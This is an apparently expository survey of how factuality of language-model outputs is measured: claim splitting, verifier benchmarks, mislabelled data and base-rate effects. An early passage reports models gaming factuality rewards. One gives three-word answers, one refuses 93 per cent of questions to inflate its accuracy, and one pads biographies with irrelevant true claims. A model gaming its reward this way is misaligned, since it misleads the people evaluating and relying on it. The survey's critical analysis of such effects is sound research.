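Developers also use these metrics as training rewards to teach models to give answers with more supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested five such methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They first tried to reproduce each method's published results and succeeded only in part. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used VeriScore to score its answers to 495 biography requests and 253 general questions.

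None of the methods made the model substantially more factual. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37 per cent against 35 for the untrained model, because it had learned to answer in about three words. Its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, and its F1@K was about 0.04. The only other significant improvement in the long answers was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, which appeared only after irrelevant claims had been removed.

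Such training may still work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a fairly small model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of the training steps used in the original paper. They also tested a model released by the developers of another method, FactAlign, and it scored higher than the model it was trained from, with an F1@100 of 0.441 against 0.415.

Refusals can distort results here as well. The KnowRL method was reported to improve accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Amatya and colleagues tested its released model on 500 of them and confirmed that accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, but this figure counts only the questions the model answered. The share it declined had risen from 10 to 93 per cent, and the number it answered correctly had fallen from nine to two.

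Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims is harder to detect. FactGRPO's reward consists mainly of the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with this reward replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer contained no facts about Suarez but scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. VeriScore has the same weakness because it drops SAFE's relevance check.

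Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model has learned to exploit the reward. But their figures give little sign that the reward caused the model to pad its answers with irrelevant claims, though it failed to discourage the padding. Removing those claims lowered the precision of the untrained model's biographies by seven points and FactGRPO's by four, so the untrained model padded its answers at least as much.

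Changes in the scoring affected the results far more than the training did.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general questions |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | the untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | the untrained model's precision falls from 35 to 14 per cent |

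Changing the source also changed the ranking of the methods. Wikipedia passages supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported. This is a much larger gap than Min and colleagues found in their sample of 30, perhaps partly because the automatic search missed relevant passages. Even with the same source and settings, VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers when Amatya and colleagues ran it twice.

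Two VeriScore authors also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported a claim in 78 per cent of cases, with a kappa of only 0.50. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97 per cent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections, so models are probably somewhat more accurate than their VeriScore precision suggests.

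## What counts as one claim

A score such as FActScore divides the number of supported claims in a text by the total number of claims, so it depends on how the text is split into claims, and there is no agreed way to do this. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences and produced different numbers of claims for 66 of them. Automatic methods differ much more. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four of them on the same collection of chatbot answers and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims.

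Researchers want a claim to be small enough for a single verdict to fit all of it. They also want it to make sense without the surrounding text and to contain only information from that text. These requirements conflict because small claims lose the words that explained them, and putting those words back makes the claims larger and can add information the text didn't contain.

### One sentence, three scores

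*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) discusses the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Suppose a report about a shop's website uses a pronoun instead: "Because the database crashed at 09:18, it went offline." The source, a log, records the crash at 09:18 but also shows that the shop had taken the website offline at 09:05 for maintenance.

| Way of splitting | Claim | Verdict | Score |
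|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest pieces | The database crashed | supported | 3/3 = 100% |
| | The crash happened at 09:18 | supported | |
| | It went offline | supported | |
| Self-contained pieces | The shop's database crashed at 09:18 | supported | 2/3 = 67% |
| | The shop's website went offline | supported | |
| | The crash caused the website to go offline | not supported | |
| No splitting | The shop's website went offline because its database crashed at 09:18 | not supported | 0/1 = 0% |

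The text and the log are the same in all three cases. Splitting the text into the smallest pieces hides its only error, the cause, and "it" could now mean the database. Without splitting, the correct parts get no credit because of that error. The middle version seems best, but its claims overlap. If the database had never crashed, the first and third claims would both fail, and one mistake would count twice.

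Tran and colleagues instruct the model to split "A because B" into A and B, which loses the causal link. They also note that "The website went offline" has no time attached, so checking it separately would require the timestamp in both claims. But the original sentence gives a time only for the crash. Rewriting the claim to say that the website went offline at 09:18 would make it easier to check but less faithful to the text.

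### No natural smallest claim

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that splitting claims into smaller ones "lacks a clear endpoint". For example, the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban can be split into one claim for each state, and those can be split again into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists".

Some researchers therefore look for the claim size that works best for the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) measures a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so one fact scores 0, two score 1 and four score 2. The verifiers it tested did not perform best on single-fact claims, which FActScore aims to produce. The paper trains a small model, DyDecomp, to decide when to split a claim.

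*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) compares several splitters on inputs ranging from single sentences to whole answers. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per input on average and a macro F1 of 65.5. DyDecomp produced 1.7 claims and scored 65.9, though with different models, so the comparison is loose. The paper's own splitter, trained with feedback from the verifier, produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and scored 69.8 without such training, so much of the paper's gain over FActScore's prompt may come from splitting less.

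### Too little context and too much

*Decontextualisation* means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the text it came from. Replacing "she" with a name is often not enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a biography that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a page about another Ann Jansson could appear to support it.

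A rewrite can also make the opposite mistake and add too much detail. It could call her the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF. That identifies her unambiguously, but a document that confirms the medal and omits her date of birth no longer supports the whole claim.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim that avoids both mistakes a *molecular fact*. It has to identify the people and events as clearly as the original text did. Of all the rewrites that do so, it should be the one that the most documents fully support. If "rugby player" is enough to identify Jason Martin, it is therefore a better description than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys".

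To measure the harm from added information, one study had a model rewrite 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" *compilation* album. The study then generated an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the added one, here that the album was a compilation. If the verifier accepted the original claim and rejected the rewrite, the addition had caused the rejection.

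This happened to 3.9 per cent of the claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 13.4 per cent with a simpler one. Some of the additions were necessary, such as "In the US" before a claim about a tax deadline. Gunjal and Durrett excluded these by hand, which left harmful cases at 1.7 and 9.6 per cent, or between 0.6 and 3.4 claims in a biography of 35. The articles were designed to expose the problem, so the rates with ordinary evidence could be lower.

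A second experiment tested for too little context. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the page about the right person.

| Version of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
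| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Simpler prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. Molecular facts were second in overall accuracy but best on unsupported claims, and their balanced accuracy was 60 per cent, against 59 for the simpler prompt. The verifier still approved about six in ten of the unsupported claims. Gunjal and Durrett also inspected 25 rewrites from each method and judged 13 of the molecular facts both clear and free of needless detail, compared with six of the rewrites from SAFE and four from the simpler prompt.

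Their method first prompts GPT-4 to check whether it has information on several people with the same name, then to add a profession, birth year or place. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the added detail may come from the model's memory rather than the text. If that detail is wrong, the rewriting introduces an error into the claim.

### Claimify's tests of a good claim

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three criteria for judging claim extraction. The text must imply each claim (*entailment*). Together, the claims must include everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest (*coverage*). For *decontextualisation*, they ask whether the missing context would change the verdict, which is more precise than asking whether a claim sounds complete.

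One of their examples is a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in the podcast's context. The claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in a split decision looks incomplete, but only one court fits that description.

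The test compares each claim with a version that contains as much context as possible. A program searches for evidence for both and checks whether the verdicts agree. The verdicts can agree even when the claim lacks context it needs. If a text calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" and the extracted claim is only that Miller is an architect, evidence about a building designer called Miller could support the claim, and the verdict might be right for the wrong reason.

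Claimify removes opinions and other uncheckable material, then resolves ambiguities, then splits what remains into claims. If the context does not settle an ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence. This prevents guessing, but an ambiguous sentence then goes unchecked even if part of it is clear and false.

The Claimify paper compares its method with three others on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. In the table, DnD is the extraction step of DnDScore. The last column gives the share of claims that passed the context test with Google results.

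| Method | Claims | Implied by the text | Checkable details covered | Passed context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify covers about as many details as SAFE, using just over half as many claims. VeriScore's claims are accurate but miss more than two-fifths of the details, so its score covers only part of the text. The methods differ little in the last column, and about a fifth of each method's claims fail. GPT-4o both extracted and judged the claims, although its entailment verdicts differed from Metropolitansky and Larson's on only five of 80 claims.

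### DnDScore

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) addresses a problem that rewriting claims creates for verification. A rewritten claim about Ann Jansson contains her medal, her nationality and her profession, so if the verifier rejects it, the rejection doesn't show which part was wrong.

Their solution is to give the verifier the small claim with its context and ask for a verdict only on the claim. The context shows which Ann Jansson the claim is about, but the source does not have to confirm every detail in the context. The method still depends on good extraction. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, about one in nine of the claims DnD produced did not follow from the text.

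### Does splitting help the verifier?

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims makes each judgement easier but requires more judgements. Suppose a verifier approves 95 per cent of true small claims. If a true sentence is split into four claims and all four must pass, the sentence passes only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), assuming the errors are independent. If the verifier would approve more than 81 per cent of such sentences when checking them whole, splitting makes it reject more true sentences. But splitting also gives it several chances to catch a false one.

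*CREDENCE* reports gains on five fact-checking datasets. One version of Qwen3-8B split the claims, and another, trained to recognise entailment, judged them.

| Dataset | No splitting | *CREDENCE* splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
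| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |

Tran and colleagues explain the large gain on SciFact with two almost identical claims about a gene variant and nerve cells. According to one, the variant delays the cells' degeneration, and according to the other, it causes it. The verifier approved both whole claims because the rest of each is true, but it rejected the false part once the claims were split.

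The explanation is plausible but can't account for the whole gain, because accuracy rose by 26 points and Tran and colleagues say that only 12 per cent of the SciFact claims join several assertions with a conjunction. With 64 supported and 124 refuted claims, always answering "refuted" would score 66 per cent, well above the result without splitting. The paper is also inconsistent about how the verdicts on the parts were combined, first describing a majority vote and later a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. Since two-thirds of the claims are refuted, the second rule could raise accuracy just by producing more "refuted" verdicts.

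Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found that how one splits a claim matters more than whether one splits it. They tested three small models on four datasets. When they forced each claim into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, accuracy on FEVER fell by up to 27.6 points. Most FEVER claims are too short to fill these slots sensibly. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contained never lowered accuracy by more than 7.4 points on any dataset, and it raised accuracy in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

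Its gains were mostly on FEVER and SciFact, where one passage usually settles a claim. On the two datasets with several retrieved documents per claim, it lowered accuracy in four of six cases. Dey and Collomosse describe a failure that may contribute to this, called *patchwork* support, in which different documents support different parts of a claim but describe different events. A novel offers many opportunities for the same mistake, since a claim about a quarrel may match the people in one scene and the quarrel in another.

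Accuracy does not show whether a verifier approved a claim for good reasons, so Dey and Collomosse also used an entailment model to measure how often the text cited for an approval implied the full claim. Splitting claims into facts raised this share in all 12 cases. For Qwen3-4B on one of the multi-document datasets, the share rose from 50 to 77 per cent, while accuracy fell from 72 to 67 per cent.

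*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a core statement with separate *qualifiers*, to keep context without scoring the claim as all-or-nothing. For a sentence giving France's population in 2026 excluding its overseas departments, the core is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the claim earns two-thirds of the credit. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore.

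For a single verdict on a short claim, however, *TriQua* did worse than checking the claim without splitting it. With the largest model, direct checking had an F1 of 86.2 and *TriQua* 85.9. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. The main cause, as in the calculation above, was that rejecting one part was enough to reject a true claim. Some of the apparent errors came from faulty labels in the benchmark.

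All three papers used SciFact, so readers can see where they disagree. The table gives accuracy for the first two papers and F1 for *TriQua*.

| Paper | Verifier | No splitting | Splitting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CREDENCE* | Qwen3-8B, trained on entailment | 54.1 | 79.9 | +25.8 |
| *The Warrant Gap* | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6 | 73.4 | +5.8 |
| *The Warrant Gap* | Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 72.3 | +2.6 |
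| *The Warrant Gap* | Gemma-2-9B | 76.1 | 73.9 | −2.2 |
| *TriQua* | Qwen3.5-397B | 89.0 | 87.2 | −1.8 |
| *TriQua* | Qwen3.5-122B | 89.0 | 85.4 | −3.6 |

Splitting claims helped the verifiers that did badly on whole claims and hurt those that did well. This pattern is tentative because the papers used different subsets and methods, and *TriQua*'s subset has only 89 claims, but it fits other results. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised verifiers, at two to four times the cost. *TriQua* cites earlier work which found that splitting can hurt strong verifiers on short claims because mistakes in the splitting carry over into the verdicts.

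Mistakes in splitting may not be the main problem. A manual review of 120 splits in *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found faults in eleven, most of them minor. Correcting these changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 examples. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps only if each small claim comes with evidence chosen for it. On two datasets, splitting brought no improvement when every small claim had the same evidence.

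*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies whole sentences without splitting or rewriting them. Its verifier, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, judges each sentence with the preceding ones as context, so it can work out what "she" or "the company" refers to. On three datasets where context matters, it beat the best earlier systems by more than 10 points of macro F1. On 14 standard datasets of single sentences, it scored 73.5 against 72.8, so the benefit seems to come from the context. The drawback is that when a rejected sentence contains several facts, the verdict does not show which one is wrong.

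### Repeated and trivial claims

Splitting also makes a precision score easy to inflate. Adding irrelevant claims can raise it, as in the padded biography in the discussion of LongFact. Adding obvious claims can too, such as that the subject was a person and had a career. *Core* (2024) shows that popular metrics often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It proposes a filter that works with existing metrics and selects the informative claims before scoring.

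The splitter can create repetition that the original text lacks. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits Ronaldo with two trophies at the football club Corinthians. *TriQua* attaches "played for Corinthians" to each trophy, which makes four units out of three facts. If the source confirmed the club but neither trophy, the score would be 2/4, or 50 per cent. Counting the club once gives 1/3, or 33 per cent. On the ChatGPT biographies, removing such duplicates reduced the average error only from 8.5 to 8.2 points, so the effect on ordinary text is small. Duplicates matter more when developers train a model to raise the score.

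Duplicate filters can also remove distinct claims. Tran and colleagues treat two claims as duplicates if their similarity score reaches 0.92. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94, although they report different acts.

### What the pieces leave out

"Anna married Tom after she learned that he had lied" and "Anna learned that Tom had lied after she married him" both split into the claims that Anna married Tom, that Tom lied, and that Anna learned of it. A novel that supports one sentence therefore supports every claim from the other, even though the order of events differs. The order has to be a separate claim, and a summary that tells ten events in sequence needs at least nine such claims.

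Splitting drops causes in the same way, along with words like "but" that contrast one fact with another. Magomere and colleagues' splitter therefore lists causal, temporal and other relations before it writes any claims. Splitting can also change who is responsible for a statement. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, FActScore's prompt turned a report of what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed.

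Emphasis is harder to preserve when a summary is split into claims, because no single claim contains it. A summary of a murder mystery could spend nine sentences on a dinner party and one on the murder, and still score 100 per cent. Omissions leave no claim to check. If a summary says that a woman abandoned her child and leaves out that soldiers forced her to go, the source may support the claim as written, but the reader gets the wrong idea of her. Dey and Collomosse count it as a separate kind of failure when omitted context would overturn the support for a claim, and their method does not fix it. FABLES used readers' comments on whole summaries to identify omissions, since verdicts on individual claims could not reveal them.

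## How good automatic verifiers are, and how good the human labels are

A verifier has to judge each claim against the source, whether or not a method splits the text into small claims. Researchers evaluate verifiers by comparing their verdicts with human labels. When the two differ, the verifier may be wrong, but recent audits found that the label is often wrong or open to dispute.

### LLM-AggreFact

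Many recent papers rate verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. It originally combined ten datasets of claims with human labels, and RAGTruth later became the eleventh. The claims come from summaries of news, interviews and meetings, and from the answers of chatbots and AI search engines. Only Wice has claims written by people, which are Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. The errors occurred naturally, unlike the artificial ones in FactCC's training data.

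The score is the balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. Each verifier must use one threshold between "supported" and "not supported" on all the datasets, which removes the advantage that older summary metrics gained from tuning a separate threshold for each dataset.

### How MiniCheck learned to check claims

MiniCheck is a small verifier trained to check all the facts in a sentence at once, which is hard. For example, one summary says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert disagrees about labor but agrees about weather. A verifier that checks only for a rough match would approve the sentence.

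There was no large collection of such errors to train on, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 create one in two ways.

The first method starts with a claim, which a model splits into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. If the fact is that a bridge opened in 1932, the sentences might be "The bridge opened a year after the tunnel" and "The tunnel opened in 1931." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and supports the claim. For an unsupported example, it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, after checking that the rest does not imply the missing fact. The same claim appears with documents that support it and with others that almost do, like the pairs in VitaminC.

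The second method starts with a real document and cuts it into three parts. GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. A program then deletes the sentences of that part one at a time, and GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. GPT-4 also compares each summary with the other two parts of the document, which may support only some of its facts.

These methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They trained a model on all 35,000. It has 770 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. The table gives the results on LLM-AggreFact's original ten datasets and the cost of checking the 13,000 test claims.

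| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | $0.85 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. AlignScore, the best earlier small verifier, needed 4.7 million training examples. GPT-4 wrote or checked most of MiniCheck's synthetic examples, so MiniCheck probably learned some of GPT-4's pattern of judging support, including its mistakes.

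The averages hide large differences between datasets. Both models scored above 86 per cent on Reveal, but on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2 and MiniCheck 59.0, and no other system did much better. Either these claims are very hard to judge or the labels are unreliable. The benchmark also gives little evidence of how verifiers perform on long sources. MiniCheck's synthetic documents average fewer than 200 words, and according to the MiniCheck paper, none of the datasets requires a verifier to combine evidence from widely separated places.

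### Mislabelled and ambiguous claims

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited the labels in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They sampled claims from SciFact, HoVer, the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and CoverBench, which contains complex claims about tables and other structured data. They first used a language model to discard about 42 per cent of them as too vague to verify, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 claims remained.

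Four large models judged each of these claims. Another model then read their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the human label, and dropped the cases where the argument was incomplete or illogical. This left 344 claims, and two of the paper's authors examined each one. If neither saw anything debatable, they counted the label as wrong when both found the model's reasoning correct, and the model's verdict as wrong when both found its reasoning incorrect. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

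| Outcome | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The models were clearly wrong in only a fifth of the disputes. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims to make a cleaner benchmark, CLEARFACTS. They put the ambiguous claims in a second benchmark, GRAYFACTS, and sorted all but 2.5 per cent of them into four kinds.

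| Ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | the source gives only part of a name, and the claim gives all of it |
| Linguistic: the wording allows several readings | 29.6% | a company calls its offensive tweet a joke and adds that "no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologised |
| Knowledge: the reader needs an outside fact | 20.1% | the claim holds only if "Red Devils" and "United" are the same club |
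| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision | 10.1% | the source gives 1000.3 and the claim 1000 |

In the "Red Devils" case, a model recognised the nickname as Manchester United's and approved the claim. An annotator who didn't follow football could reasonably have rejected it. Seo and colleagues classified the case as a matter of knowledge, but later noticed that it also depends on context, because the reader has to work out which "United" the text means. A benchmark could settle such cases with a rule about how much a reader is expected to know, but the 14 datasets probably differed in how much they expected.

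Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the verifiers. The table gives macro F1 for the top five of the nine that Seo and colleagues ranked. The MiniCheck model in the table is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | Rank | CLEARFACTS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
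| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

One objection is that Seo and colleagues re-examined a label only if at least one of their four models disagreed with it, so a wrong label stayed if the annotator and all four models made the same mistake. Every correction therefore changed at least one of these models' answers from wrong to right, while MiniCheck gained only if it agreed with the corrected label. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but related models remained in it. OpenAI made o1, which was ranked, and two of the four, and one of the others was a larger Llama model. The reviewers also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but not to trust it fully.

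This objection is stronger against the new ranking than against the finding that many labels are wrong. Two people agreed on each of the 117 corrections, and they rejected the models' arguments in 68 other cases. But MiniCheck's fall to fifth place depends on small gaps. It is half a point behind the fourth-place model, and with about 1,600 claims, that difference could easily be due to chance. Its 4.2-point gap to o1 is less likely to be due to chance.

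The GRAYFACTS results need similar care. o1 scored 9.4 and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, which Seo and colleagues call unintuitive. Both are far below what random guessing would get, as one would expect for claims chosen because similar models had disagreed with the label.

The combined 16 per cent for wrong and ambiguous labels doesn't describe the original datasets, as the paper warns. The first filter had already removed many unclear claims, and nobody checked the 1,405 claims that the pipeline passed over.

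MiniCheck has difficulty combining facts, a weakness that doesn't depend on the disputed labels. The best verifier overall was o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, which scored 88.7. MiniCheck-7B trailed it by more than 10 points on HoVer and by more than 15 on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues improved their own small model on both benchmarks by training it on synthetic claims that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

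### Equal scores, different errors

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, 45 from each dataset. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than MiniCheck, which came out two years earlier, but it still scored in the mid-seventies. The row on rejected claims is calculated from the paper's published counts.

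| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| False approval rate | 14% | 23% |
| Supported claims rejected | 27% | 18% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra have similar balanced accuracy but make different errors. Jev approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra approved 28, but GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. Anyone using a verifier to keep errors out of published text would care most about the false approval rate, while someone with few reviewers might prefer a verifier that rejects fewer supported claims.

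The sample is large enough to establish the difference in false approvals but not to rank GPT-6 Astra and Jev by balanced accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in balanced accuracy runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. RAGTruth contributes only four unsupported claims, so one more error on them would lower a verifier's overall score by 1.1 points, twice the gap between the systems. A small change in the set-up also reversed the ranking. When Do Rosario and Atef corrected an omission in GPT-6 Astra's prompt, its score rose from 73.1 to 73.8, which put it ahead of Jev.

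The comparison is also weak evidence of the best GPT-6 Astra can do. The prompt required a one-word answer and forbade any reasoning in the output, and the model used no internal reasoning tokens on 407 of the 495 claims. A higher reasoning setting brought the score to only 74.1, but the prompt was the same and the typical answer still used just 21 reasoning tokens. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification, so the company has an interest in cheap verifiers. They disclose this and have released their predictions. They also tried to include MiniCheck, but dropped it because their version scored 61.6 instead of the published 75.0.

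Noisy labels could explain why scores have stayed in the seventies, especially because balanced accuracy magnifies errors in a small class. Suppose annotators label 90 claims as supported and 10 as unsupported, but four of the 10 are actually supported. Only 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, yet a perfect verifier would seem to catch six of the 10 unsupported claims, and its balanced accuracy would be 80 per cent. Something like this may have happened in the CNN/DailyMail part of LLM-AggreFact, where Seo and colleagues started with 47 unsupported claims and had 21 left after cleaning.

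In do Rosario and Atef's 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Jev were both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Wrong labels would produce that pattern, but so would claims that are hard for both systems. They took the labels as given, and nobody has re-examined those 66 claims, so the comparison does not show whether wrong labels are the cause.

Jev may be more practical for checking only the claims to which it gives its most confident probability estimates. When it answered only the most confident 35 per cent, its false approval rate fell to 2.1 per cent, but a person or a stronger model would still have to check the other 65 per cent. Do Rosario and Atef also simulated sending Jev's less certain claims, about 30 per cent of the total, to GPT-6 Astra. This scored 74.1 for a third of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra for every claim, but sending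 a similar share at random did about as well, within the margin of error.

### When few claims are unfaithful

Benchmarks contain a much higher share of unsupported claims than good summaries do. Suppose 2 per cent of the claims in a set of summaries are unfaithful. A verifier catches 90 per cent of these (its *sensitivity*) and approves 95 per cent of the faithful ones (its *specificity*). For 10,000 claims, it would give the following verdicts.

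| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Faithful claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The verifier reports that 6.7 per cent of the claims are unfaithful, more than three times the true rate. Only 180 of its 670 alarms are right, or about 27 per cent. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5 per cent, far above anything on LLM-AggreFact. With the error rates of GPT-6 Astra in the table above, it would flag 28 per cent of the claims, and about one alarm in 16 would be right. (The real figure might be better, since some of the supported claims that GPT-6 Astra rejected may have had the wrong label.)

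The problem shrinks as errors become more common. If 10 per cent of claims were unfaithful, roughly the rate for the best summariser in FABLES, the verifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would flag 13.5 per cent of claims, and two-thirds of those would be unfaithful.

False alarms also make good and bad summarisers look more similar than they are. A summariser with 4 per cent unfaithful claims has twice the error rate of one with 2 per cent, but the verifier would flag 8.4 per cent of the first's claims and 6.7 per cent of the second's.

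In principle, anyone who knows a verifier's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2 per cent. However, this estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 4 per cent instead of 5, the estimate would rise to 3.1 per cent.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tried this correction on four subsets of RAGTruth. They measured a verifier's error rates on the output of one language model and used them to correct its estimates for the others. On average, this halved the error on one subset, from 14.4 to 7.2 points, but made the estimates worse on the other three. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points. The correction did especially badly when the error rates came from the most accurate language model,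 whose output contained too few unsupported claims to measure the verifier's sensitivity. Choosing a new cut-off for the verifier's scores, so that its reported rate matched the human one for that model, reduced the error on all four subsets. Both methods require human labels from the kind of text being checked.

### Errors that distort rankings

Godbole and Jia found that verifiers do not make the same errors on every system's output, so their estimates may put systems in the wrong order as well as being too high or too low. They compared five verifiers on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact. The two best, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4 per cent, but they often flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either were flagged by both. Their balanced accuracy on ExpertQA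 was the same, but GPT-4-turbo approved 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse.

A verifier's balanced accuracy doesn't predict whether it will overestimate or underestimate a summariser's error rate. On summaries of interviews, all five verifiers had a balanced accuracy between 68 and 72 per cent. For the summariser with the fewest errors, however, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by 12 points, and one of the small MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11. A researcher who relied on GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the task was almost solved. When a single bad claim was enough to count a summary as unfaithful, GPT-4-turbo's underestimate reached 30 points for one summariser.

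Part of the cause is that verifiers rely heavily on shared wording. They approve many unsupported claims that copy most of their words from the source. On summaries and long answers with the most copying, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also reject supported claims more often when the claims paraphrase the source.

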